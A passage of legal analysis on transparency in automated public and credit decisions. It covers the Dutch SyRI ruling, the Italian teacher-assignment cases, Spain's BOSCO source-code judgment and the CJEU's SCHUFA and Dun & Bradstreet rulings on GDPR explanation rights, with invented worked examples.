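The minister could keep a risk report for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person it concerned. People could consult the register of reports, but those who had not been told about a report might have no reason to check. The only announcement the law required was a notice in the Government Gazette that a project was starting.

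The government gave a few examples of possible indicators but kept the actual list, the points and the cut-off secret. Suppose Mr Bakker, who receives welfare, gets 3 points for renting several lock-up garages, 4 for registering several vehicles within a few months, and 5 for a bank account that the tax authority knows about but the welfare office does not. If the cut-off is 10, his total of 12 makes him a potential hit. But two of the vehicles belong to another man with the same name, and without those 4 points he would score 8. An analyst might notice the mix-up, but Mr Bakker could not, because he would not know about the report, the indicators or the data. By contrast, Mrs Dunn, whose housing benefit fell because of her risk score, received a letter that included the score.

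The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. It launched five projects from 2015 onwards, including some in neighbourhoods of Rotterdam and Haarlem.

### Why the legislation was disproportionate

A coalition of civil society groups sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV later joined them. The court dismissed the claims of two writers who also took part, because they had not shown any concrete link between SyRI and their own lives. Almost anyone would have had this difficulty, since officials did not notify the people whose data they processed. The case could still go ahead because Dutch law allows organisations to sue in the general interest.

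Unlike Robodebt, SyRI had explicit statutory authority, so the groups challenged the legislation itself under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted much of the government's defence. They agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology for it. The government had cited losses of €153 million from social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion from welfare fraud, which the groups did not dispute. The groups argued that SyRI had produced no results, but the judges held that the state did not have to prove SyRI's effectiveness in advance. They also did not consider risk profiles unlawful in themselves. Earlier Dutch rulings had accepted such profiles where officials matched a limited set of data and could justify the profile by objective criteria.

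The legislation failed because it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that the 17 categories excluded, and they considered that a risk report significantly affected the person it concerned. An intrusion on this scale needed strong safeguards, but the legislation did not reveal which facts indicated a higher risk, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. Neither the court nor the people whose data was processed could therefore check whether the intrusion was justified. The ruling thus made transparency a condition of proportionality, though not an absolute one, since the judges objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate" for it.

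The risk of discrimination made the lack of insight more serious. The groups argued that searching only in problem districts would confirm those districts' reputation. This can happen even when fraud is equally common elsewhere. If 5 percent of households commit fraud in each of two districts, and officials investigate 200 households in one and 20 in the other, they will find about ten cases in the first and one in the second. The judges did not consider the choice of districts disproportionate in every case, but they saw a risk that SyRI would make connections based on low socio-economic status or an immigrant background. Nobody outside the government could tell whether it had dealt with that risk.

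The government pointed out that human analysts removed false positives. The judges thought this was not enough because the analysts' method was secret too. Later that year, an English court rejected a similar argument about police facial recognition.

The legislation also lacked an independent check on the use of data. Each participating body decided whether its own files were necessary, but no independent party assessed the combined files before a project began. The steering group that advised the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud, and its advice was not binding. The government had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation as a whole but not of each project, and the judges noted that there had been only five projects.

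### What secrecy cost the government

The two sides disagreed about what SyRI was. The groups called it a dragnet that used deep learning and data mining. The Council of State, as an adviser to the government, had also associated SyRI with self-learning systems. The government replied that SyRI only compared existing facts using "a simple decision tree".

The judges could not tell whether this was true, because the government had given them neither the model nor any other objectively verifiable information. They accepted, based on what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time. But the legislation permitted deep learning and let officials adjust the model after each project, so the judges assessed what the law allowed as well as what the government said it was doing. Even if SyRI was simple, that did little to help the government in court. The Dutch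 government had chosen secrecy itself, unlike the Houston school district, whose case was weakened by a vendor's trade secret.

The government argued that it had to keep the indicators secret because people would adjust their behaviour if they knew them. This is a serious objection to publishing a fraud model. A benefit claimant who knew that registering three vehicles within three months added points could register the third a month later. The objection is weaker for other indicators. Someone whose bank account is known to the tax authority but not to the welfare office can remove the discrepancy by declaring the account, which is what the government wants.

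The judges did not dismiss the government's concern, but they said that a state which keeps a model secret must compensate with other safeguards, and that the SyRI legislation did not have enough of them. They did not specify what would have been enough. An independent review of each project and published validation results would have met two of their criticisms without giving fraudsters much help. Confidential review by a court might also have let the government show how SyRI worked without disclosing it to the public.

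The groups had asked for the risk models from two projects. The judges refused to order disclosure, even though the groups had won partly because the model was secret. They noted that the administrative courts offered a procedure with sufficient safeguards, and held that the state did not have to hand over the model just because the legislation was unlawful. They also declined to order the destruction of all data collected for SyRI.

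The court also left other questions open. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Jak (2018), in *Een black box voor een black box*, had already asked what this meant for automated decisions by public bodies. The groups argued that a risk report was a decision covered by Article 22. The government denied this and said it would meet the exceptions in any case. The judges held that a report had a significant effect on a person even if no investigation followed, but because Article 8 of the Convention was enough to resolve the case, they did not decide whether Article 22 applied or rule on the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. They also did not decide whether the legislation was clear and foreseeable enough to provide a legal basis under Article 8.

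### A trial-court ruling without an appeal

The judgment formally made the SyRI provisions non-binding only for the organisations that won the case and the people whose interests they represented, but in practice it ended SyRI nationwide. State Secretary Van Ark announced in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2020) that the government would not appeal or process new requests to use the system.

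One of her reasons was that SyRI had not proved efficient or effective. The groups had made a similar point in court and lost on it. Giving up SyRI was also easy by then, because no projects were running and no requests had arrived for some time. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that Rotterdam and several other municipalities had stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

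The ruling became influential abroad partly because there were few others like it. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had supported the groups' case. In Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), he called it one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped welfare authorities from using digital technology on human rights grounds. In the Netherlands, Dommering (2020) wrote a case note on it for *Nederlandse Jurisprudentie*, a leading series of law reports. But because the government did not appeal, no higher court decided whether Article 8 requires this much transparency. Another judge could read the Convention differently, particularly if the system were narrower or the government were willing to explain it.

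### Profiling after SyRI

Profiling in Dutch social security continued after SyRI. The judgment left in place Section 64 of the same act, which allows public bodies to exchange data to combat fraud. Van Ark wrote that risk-based supervision and the joint investigation teams would continue, and that she wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards.

A broader bill on data sharing was already before parliament. Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), a letter on behalf of the SyRI coalition, reminded the cabinet that its members had jointly decided not to appeal the ruling. Parliament nevertheless passed the bill in 2024. The act took effect in 2025 and gives several named partnerships a legal basis for combining and analysing personal data, mainly to fight financial and organised crime. It revives large-scale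 data sharing between authorities but does not recreate SyRI as a general tool against welfare fraud.

Discrimination in risk selection also remained a concern. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's risk model for childcare benefits had used applicants' nationality as an indicator. In February 2023, an appeal court ruled against the border police's use of ethnicity in deciding whom to check. Parliament asked what that ruling meant for other public services, and the Dutch government (2023) replied in a letter that also covered its position on risk profiles.

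The disclosure rule from the nitrogen and property tax cases still applies, but it may not help someone a model has only selected for investigation. Suppose a municipality stops Mr Bakker's welfare because investigators found an undeclared bank account. He can demand the data and assumptions behind that decision. The municipality could reply that it based the decision on the bank account, not on the score that led investigators to him. If a court accepted this, he would not learn why he was selected, and neither would neighbours whom the same model selected but investigators cleared.

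## Italy and Spain: the right to see the source code

Courts in Italy and Spain have ordered ministries to release source code, whereas the judges in The Hague struck down the SyRI legislation without making the Dutch state hand over its risk model. In 2015 and 2016, Italy's education ministry used software to assign tens of thousands of teachers to schools across the country. Some had to move to distant provinces and found that colleagues with fewer points had got posts closer to home. The ministry gave them no reasons, and no official had considered their cases individually.

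### Teachers sent to distant provinces

The assignments followed a 2015 law that combined a mass hiring plan with a national round of transfers. Teachers had points for factors such as years of service, and they listed the places they preferred. When a program applies such rules, a small choice in its design can produce results that look arbitrary.

Suppose Ms Conti has 80 points and Mr Ferri has 60. Both put Bari first and Milan second, and Bari has one vacancy. If the program works through a single list, Ms Conti gets Bari. If it places Ms Conti in a first round and saves the Bari vacancy for a second, she goes to Milan and Mr Ferri gets Bari. The ministry may have had a lawful reason to save the vacancy, or a programmer may have misread the rules. Ms Conti can't tell which if the ministry's letter tells her only that she is going to Milan.

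Italian law has given people access to administrative documents since 1990. *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures* (2026) explains that before then, people could learn of a procedure that concerned them only once it was complete. A teachers' union used the right of access to request the program's source code, but the ministry offered a description in plain Italian instead. In 2017 the regional administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to release the code. The judges reasoned that a description was no substitute for the code because the software had in effect made the decision.

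### Three rulings by the Council of State

Two years later the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled on the assignments themselves. In ruling 2270/2019, the judges welcomed the use of software for repetitive procedures that leave officials no discretion. But they treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule that people had written and a computer merely applied, so it had to be transparent, reasonable and proportionate like any other rule. The ministry had to test and update it, and judges had to be able to review it in full.

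The resulting standard of intelligibility is demanding. An authority must disclose who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it reaches a decision, what it prioritises and which data it uses. It must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, in language that citizens and judges can understand. The judges held that the procedure was unlawful simply because it was impossible to understand how the program had distributed the posts. On that reasoning, Ms Conti would not have to prove that the program made a mistake.

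The regional court in Rome had meanwhile gone further and held that software could never replace an official's own assessment. In ruling 8472/2019, the Council of State rejected such a broad ban. Italian lawyers had at first accepted computerised decisions only where the law left no discretion, but the judges saw no reason in principle to exclude algorithms from discretionary decisions. The teachers still won, because nobody could explain why their place in the ranking had not got them the posts they expected. The judges set out three principles, drawing largely on the GDPR, and repeated them in ruling 881/2020:

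- people must be able to learn that an automated process exists and understand the logic it follows;
- a human must be able to check the automated decision and confirm or overrule it;
- the authority must prevent discriminatory effects, including by correcting inaccurate data.

The judges also refused to let the companies that had written the software invoke commercial confidentiality. They reasoned that the companies had accepted the transparency required of public power when they supplied a tool for exercising it. In Houston, by contrast, the vendor could keep its software secret, but the school district risked having to stop using the scores. A company that sells to Italian authorities has to consider disclosure before it signs the contract.

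Italian legislation has since adopted much of this. Article 30 of the 2023 public contracts code applies the three principles to automated decisions about public contracts. It also requires authorities that buy or develop such software to make sure the source code is available. Law 132 of September 2025 requires public bodies that use AI to let people know how it works and makes a human official responsible for the final decision.

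Law 132 may not cover a program like the one that assigned the teachers, because the law uses the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, argues that the Spanish program BOSCO falls outside that definition because it has no autonomy and cannot adapt. Another Spanish scholar, Juli Ponce Solé, disagrees. If Tahirí Moreno is right, people in Italy affected by fixed-rule software must still rely mainly on the Council of State's rulings.

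### How BOSCO decides on the electricity discount

BOSCO determines who is entitled to the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. The energy ministry introduced it in November 2017. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on access to its code, describes the procedure:

- A customer applies to an electricity supplier, which enters the details of everyone in the household.
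- BOSCO checks whether they meet the legal conditions. It has connections to sensitive records, including tax and social security data.
- The supplier sees a green or a red flag, but not the data behind it.
- The supplier must follow the result and pass it on to the customer.

BOSCO gives no reason for a red flag unless it could not complete the check. The judges thought it reasonable not to tell a private supplier why a customer had failed, but the ministry gave customers no other way to find out. Customers could complain to the consumer authorities, but they would not know which condition they had supposedly failed to meet.

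Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, wrote in *Towards transparency of automated decisions* that it had revealed significant errors in BOSCO in 2019. In court it cited two of them: the program refused some widows, and it asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. Tahirí Moreno writes that configuration errors led the program to refuse thousands of vulnerable people who met the conditions.

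### Seven years of refusals

In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specifications, its test results, its source code and any other document that would show how it worked. The ministry did not reply. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, the body that handles complaints about access to information, granted access to everything except the code. Susana de la Sierra explains in El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* that the council rejected the ministry's arguments about national and public security but accepted that intellectual property protected the code.

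Civio then went to court and lost twice, in December 2021 and April 2024. Both courts accepted the security argument that the council had rejected. They relied on a report by a government IT official, who warned that an attacker studying the code might find an unknown flaw and use it to read applicants' data, including whether they had a disability or had suffered gender-based violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) highlights the official's further claim that attackers could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

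The Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear the case. By then the Transparency Council had changed its view on access to algorithms, and it withdrew from the appeal, leaving the government to defend the refusal alone.

### Why intellectual property was not enough

Civio had first argued that BOSCO was a regulation or an administrative act, neither of which Spanish law protects by copyright. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this argument, which resembles the Italian approach. The judges regarded BOSCO as a tool that suppliers use to check conditions set elsewhere. They held that copyright protects its code, a point Civio had conceded at the hearing.

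The government still lost, because an exception under Spain's transparency law only requires the authority to weigh disclosure against the interests the exception protects. The authority must show that a refusal is justified and proportionate in the particular case. The judges gave little weight to the risk of someone exploiting BOSCO without permission. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their investment, but the state had created the program to carry out a public duty and was not selling it.

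The judges added that the government could reduce the remaining risk by attaching conditions to access. It could, for instance, forbid Civio to publish the code or use it for other purposes, or make Civio sign a confidentiality agreement. New Jersey judges had taken a similar approach to a DNA program in *Pickett*.

Such conditions would matter more for software owned by a company. Tahirí Moreno thinks private ownership would weigh much more heavily against disclosure, but that conditional access could still make disclosure possible. The Italian judges addressed private ownership more directly, holding that vendors had accepted transparency when they supplied the software.

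### Why a general security risk was not enough

The security argument was harder to answer. The lower courts had accepted as a fact that disclosure would make BOSCO more vulnerable, and the Supreme Court could not reopen questions of fact, but it could decide whether that justified withholding the code. In a report that the government submitted as evidence, the National Cryptologic Centre stated that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of "any" application more severe. The judges reasoned that if this were enough to justify a refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. The lower courts had not weighed the risk against the reasons for disclosure.

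The judges then weighed the risks and benefits of disclosure themselves. The code contained no personal data, and the government had described BOSCO as a merely auxiliary tool, so it was hard to argue that disclosure posed a grave danger. Outside experts might also find flaws that the ministry had missed. Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app, Radar COVID, although that app handled sensitive information too.

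This part of the judgment is more persuasive against vague warnings than against specific ones. The judges described the security benefits of openness as only potential. A ministry would have a better case if it could point to a particular flaw and show that an attacker could reach tax records through it. Even then, the ministry can usually repair a flaw it can identify, so the argument would support a delay or confidential access better than a permanent refusal.

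### The multiplier effect

The judges gave several reasons why the public interest in BOSCO's code was unusually strong. The program affected people at risk of energy poverty, made decisions without human involvement, and did not explain them. Spain had no independent authority that checked such programs. The lack of explanations also made errors difficult to detect, and the program repeated each error automatically, which the judges called a "multiplier effect".

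An invented rule shows how this works. Suppose that a household qualifies for a discount if its annual income is no more than €12,000, plus €3,000 for each child, plus €2,000 if there is only one parent. A programmer writes:

limit = 12,000 + 3,000 × children

if one parent: limit = 12,000 + 2,000

The second line should have added €2,000 to the limit already calculated. Instead it replaces that limit and wipes out the allowance for children. Ms Vidal earns €17,000 and raises two children alone. Her limit should be

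12,000 + 6,000 + 2,000 = €20,000

but the program uses €14,000 and returns a red flag.

If 6,000 single parents a year have incomes between the wrong limit and the right one, the program rejects all of them, while officials who made the same mistake in 1% of cases would reject 60.

The government had offered a functional explanation, a description of what BOSCO does. In the invented case, the ministry might correctly explain that the limit rises for children and for single parents, because that is what it told the programmer to do. Testing the program only on couples would not reveal the mistake either. But a programmer who read the two lines next to the regulation would probably notice it within minutes. The Tribunal Supremo ordered full access for essentially this reason, because without the code Civio could not verify exactly whether BOSCO's instructions matched the law. As a fallback,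 Civio had asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision, but the judges granted its main request.

### How far the judgment reaches

The judges declared that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to source code, and their order concerns only BOSCO. Tahirí Moreno therefore considers the direct effects narrow, though he expects other courts to follow the reasoning. Civio made a broader claim after its victory, writing that the ruling now applies to every program that public authorities use and that affects citizens. But an agency that gave reasons, had officials check refusals and bought its software from a company could argue that its case was different.

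A second case may clarify this. The day before the BOSCO judgment, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the Transparency Council's appeal over the program the Madrid region uses to draw lots for the panels that select civil servants.

As de la Sierra points out in El Derecho, Civio had used a right of access to information, so the judges did not review or overturn any individual refusal. A widow whom BOSCO had wrongly rejected would still have to pursue her own complaint. But Civio did not need a client with a rejected application, because anyone may use the transparency law without giving a reason. This avoids the problem that the two writers had in the SyRI case, where they could not show that the system had affected them.

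### An order the government has not carried out

The government had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio's management report for that year, and Civio planned to seek enforcement in 2026. Around the beginning of December 2026, more than a year after the judgment, Civio listed the code as "ordered but not complied with" in *Te van a deber muchas explicaciones*, an appeal for new members. Civio has an interest in publicising the delay, but it knows whether the code has arrived because the government must deliver it to Civio.

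The delay fits a wider pattern of noncompliance. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that Spain's central government had not obeyed between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 that regional and local authorities had not. It attributes this to a lack of consequences, and writes that nobody responsible for withholding BOSCO's code has faced any.

Delay particularly damages a right of access. SyRI ended after the ruling against it, but the Spanish judges did not suspend BOSCO, so the ministry can keep using the program while it withholds the code. An order barring further automatic refusals until the ministry released the code would have given it a stronger reason to comply, but Civio had not asked for one.

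### Whether Civio needed the code

Tahirí Moreno welcomes the judgment's general approach but believes that the judges made a basic factual mistake. BOSCO applies fixed conditions that leave no room for discretion, so an applicant can demonstrate an error just by showing that she meets them, without reading any code. He considers the missing reasons and the lack of a human check far more serious. He argues that an official who compared the refusals with the applications would quickly have noticed that most of the refusals were simple machine errors.

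In November 2024 the Spanish data protection authority classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under the GDPR. It sanctioned the ministry for failing to guarantee human intervention, assess the program's impact on data protection or tell people about the automated decisions.

Tahirí Moreno is right that Ms Vidal needs a letter stating the €14,000 limit the program applied to her, and an official who can correct it. The EU Court of Justice had held earlier in 2025 that handing over an algorithm does not amount to an explanation. Civio also found its first errors without the code, which suggests that documents and complaints can reveal a lot.

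Individual complaints are an unreliable way to find an error that affects thousands of people. Each applicant has to suspect a mistake, complain and win, and the program may then keep repeating it for everyone else, as happened with Robodebt. Applicants are unlikely to complain about an error in their favour. Someone who reads the code can find both kinds of error before anyone complains. Access to code is most useful to organisations with technical expertise, such as Civio, while individuals need reasons for the decisions made about them. The Italian standard provides for both by requiring openness about the algorithm and a translation into ordinary language.

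### What the code can reveal

Source-code access suits BOSCO and the Italian teacher program because both were translated from written rules. A reader can check the program against the regulation, condition by condition. If the regulation grants €2,000 to single parents, some line of the program should add that amount for them. If the program contains a condition that is not in the regulation, such as an extra consent form for large families, the authority has to justify it or remove it.

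Even for these programs, correct code does not guarantee a correct decision, because the data may be wrong. The authority must also release the version it uses. Civio requested BOSCO's code in 2018, and if the ministry released the code from that year, later changes could go unchecked. Auditors would need the history of changes and a way to confirm that the published code produces the same results as the running program.

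This comparison is largely impossible for trained models. Tahirí Moreno suggests that machine-learning systems are the ones for which access to code might really be necessary. Their code could show which data the developers used and how they trained the model, which might expose an unlawful input such as nationality. But no line would contain Ms Vidal's income limit, so an auditor could test the model on invented households but could not check it against the regulation line by line.

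## The EU Court of Justice: credit scores and the right to an explanation

The two leading rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on automated decisions concern private credit agencies, but their interpretation of the GDPR also applies to public bodies, such as benefits offices, in every EU country. In both cases, national judges had asked the Court what the GDPR means, and it answered without deciding who should win. These rulings deal with what a person can learn about a decision on her own case, whereas the Spanish ruling on BOSCO gave a foundation access to source code.

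### Articles 22 and 15

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use the data;
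- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A public body usually needs a law that authorises the decision, and the CJEU has held that this law must guarantee the same minimum rights.

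Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to ask the controller whether it makes automated decisions of this kind. If it does, it must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and envisaged consequences of the decisions for them. Articles 13 and 14 require it to provide the same information without a request.

Lawyers disagreed about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation only in recital 71, which is part of its preamble and not binding by itself. Articles 13 and 14, which use the same words as Article 15, often apply before the controller has decided anything. Wachter and her co-authors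 concluded that people could demand a general description of the system but not the reasons for a particular result.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted that anyone could neatly separate the two kinds of explanation. Mrs Dunn's housing benefit score supports this doubt, because the general formula and her own data together show why she scored 71.

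The argument remained unresolved for almost eight years. The first of the two cases the Court ruled on was about who had made the decision.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to make their payments. It assumes that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics. SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

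The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse refused to intervene, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the CJEU held that it could, provided that a third party "draws strongly" on the score. The case met that condition because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

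The ruling closed a gap in responsibility. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to tell OQ anything about the logic behind her score. The bank might have had to, but banks generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores.

The ruling also means the score itself must fall within an exception to Article 22. That is difficult for a credit agency, which normally has no contract with the people it scores. Germany had a statutory provision on the use of scores, but the Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it was a sufficient legal basis, and the CJEU left them to decide.

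The same kind of question arises when public officials act on scores. In 2020, the SyRI judges left open whether a risk report was a decision under Article 22. Since *SCHUFA*, a person has a better argument that it is, at least if officials follow the reports almost automatically. If Mrs Dunn's caseworker signs a cut whenever the vendor's software returns 70 or more, the score may count as the decision despite the signature. The CJEU did not say how often users must follow a score for it to count as the decision. If caseworkers departed from it in three cases out of ten, a court could decide either way.

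### A phone contract for €10 a month

In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The information the agency later gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

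The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy. In October 2019, the Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had violated Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify withholding the information. That decision became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. CK asked the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, to act. The city refused on 13 January 2020, according to Vienna's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022).

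The Vienna court now had to determine exactly what the agency must hand over, and appointed an expert. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert thought CK needed at least:

- the personal data that the agency had used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
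- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The Vienna judges thought the agency should also give CK a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, because she could not verify its account with anything less. Without such a check, they reasoned, a controller could give false information. But the list would include other people's data, and the agency considered its method a trade secret, so the judges referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

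The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and the result it produced. Like Selbst and Powles, the Court reasoned from the purpose of the information, which is to let people contest a decision effectively. They cannot do so if they do not understand the reasons for it. The right applies only to automated decisions under Article 22, so people may receive much less if a human decided with the software's help.

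The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. The person must be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not understand it. The controller must explain the calculation even if it is complex. Unlike the Court's 2022 ruling on air passengers' records, which excluded self-learning systems, this ruling did not exclude any type of model.

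The word "actually" matters in CK's case because a general account of credit scoring, or a plausible reason written afterwards, would not explain why a woman with an apparently good score was refused a €10 contract. The Court said that if the Vienna judges found a difference between the score the agency had reported to her and the assessment behind the refusal, the agency had to explain it.

### One score under both standards

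An invented score shows how far the Court's standard differs from the expert's list. Ms Lang, who is 24, applies for a phone contract. The phone company automatically refuses anyone with a score below 450. A credit agency starts from 300 points and adds points for three factors:

| Factor | Data on file | Interval | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 24 | under 25 | 20 |
| Time at current address | 8 months | under 1 year | 10 |
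| Late payers in her district | 6 percent | 4 to 8 percent | 80 |

Her score is

300 + 20 + 10 + 80 = 410

Ms Lang has in fact lived at her address for 18 months. People who have lived at an address for one to five years receive 50 points, so she should have scored 450 and got the contract. With the expert's list, she can find the wrong date, see that it puts her in the wrong interval and redo the sum.

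She can also test whether the agency has told her the truth. Suppose the list of other scores includes a man of 30 who has lived in the same district for two years. He should receive 60 points for his age, 50 for his address and 80 for the district, which brings his score to 490. If the list shows 440, the agency has made a mistake or has not disclosed the formula it really uses.

Under the Court's standard, the agency could send her a short letter stating that it used her age, her time at her address and the share of late payers in her district, and explaining how each affected her score. The letter could add that she would have scored 450 if she had lived at her address for at least a year. The CJEU expressly suggested that, for profiling like that in CK's case, a court could accept information on how far different data would have changed the result. Counterfactual explanations therefore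 have some legal recognition, though controllers don't have to provide them and courts don't have to accept them.

Most people would find this letter more useful than the formula. Ms Lang would notice the wrong date at once. But the Court did not say which change a controller should choose, so the agency could pick one that wouldn't help her challenge the score, such as being a year older. Her general right to a copy of her data partly makes up for this, because the copy would show the eight months. Neither the letter nor the copy would show that the agency had used a different formula.

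The figure for her district might be harder to obtain. On 11 June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court ruled that general economic statistics do not become personal data just because an agency uses them to score someone, so the general right to a copy of one's data does not cover them. As PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* points out, the judges did not decide whether an agency must disclose such figures as part of the logic under Article 15(1)(h).

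### Trade secrets go to a judge or regulator

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must submit it to the competent regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

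In this confidential review, a judge could look at the other people's scores on the expert's list, confirm that the agency had applied the formula it described, and tell CK the result without showing her the list. The agency would keep its method from competitors but could not avoid review just by claiming that the method was secret.

Under this arrangement, the person must trust a check that she cannot repeat. The regulator or court also needs enough expertise to find a fault, and the Vienna judges needed an outside expert just to decide what to ask for. The EU standard gives people a better right to an account they can understand than the Houston standard did, but a weaker right to test it. In Houston, a teacher had to be able to verify her score, either alone or through her own expert.

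CK won in Luxembourg more than five years after an Austrian court first ruled for her, and the 2019 order had still not been enforced. The CJEU caused part of the delay by suspending her case for over a year to wait for the ruling in *SCHUFA*. The case then returned to the court in Vienna, which still had to specify what the agency must disclose. No later ruling from that court appears to be public.

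### How specific an explanation must be

Two weeks after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent a circular to the credit agencies' trade association. The authority wrote that agencies had to refer to the individual case, not just describe their method in general terms, and could be fined if they failed to comply.

In September 2025, the authority applied both CJEU rulings to a man who had tried to switch energy supplier. The new supplier sent him a welcome email and, within a minute, another refusing him because of his credit rating. It had automatically retrieved a score from the credit agency KSV1870. According to his complaint, the score was 403, on a scale where lower is better, and the supplier appeared to refuse anyone at 400 or above. The supplier told him to ask the agency, which replied that the supplier alone had decided. After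 he objected, the agency recalculated and lowered the score, but by the time the supplier offered him another tariff, he had signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

In *Datenschutzbeschwerde (Automatisierte Entscheidungen im Einzelfall einschließlich Profiling)* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde gave both companies four weeks to state which of his data went into the score, the mathematical and statistical principles behind it, and how much and in what way each item affected the result. An average person had to be able to understand the answer. This is more than a single counterfactual but less than the formula and intervals on the Vienna expert's list. In Ms Lang's case, an agency could not mention her age but leave out her address.

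The authority reached different conclusions on whether the two companies had been allowed to decide automatically. It held that the agency had acted unlawfully because it had no contract with the man, no statutory authority and no consent, and it banned the agency from calculating scores on him for such decisions unless he consented. The supplier's automated refusal was lawful because it was necessary for a contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month, and at half an hour each, checking them by hand would take

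6,000 × 0.5 = 3,000 hours

or about 18 full-time employees. The authority considered this an unreasonable burden.

The result is odd because the supplier may automatically use a score that the agency may not automatically produce. The calculation also favours the supplier, because employees would only have to check the refusals if the software approved the good applications. The authority thought it was enough that applicants could ask for a review after a refusal, though the delay had already left this man worse off.

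OQ's own case followed a similar course in Germany. In late 2025 the Wiesbaden court ruled that SCHUFA had not properly explained her score of 85.96 percent, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. The chamber of commerce IHK Saarland reports that the judges required an individualised account of the procedure and principles SCHUFA had applied. They ordered the Hesse regulator to take action against SCHUFA but let it choose the means. The ruling came seven years after OQ first complained in October 2018.

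### Proving that there was a decision

Companies can avoid these duties by arguing that no automated decision took place. Two Bavarian courts disagreed on this within a month. The regional court LG München II (2025) dismissed a claim because it found no decision under Article 22, and held that the agency could also rely on its trade secret. LG Bayreuth, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), presumed that a company that pays for a score is strongly influenced by it, unless someone shows otherwise.

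Austria applies a stricter rule. A man asked a credit agency to explain his credit score, which a mail-order company had retrieved in April 2019. A lower court ordered the agency to answer because companies generally relied on its scores. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned that judgment on the same day as its ruling on statistics. It held that the right under Article 15(1)(h) applies only if a concrete decision had legal effects for the person or significantly affected him. A possible effect is not enough, and the lower court had made no findings about what the mail-order company did with the score.

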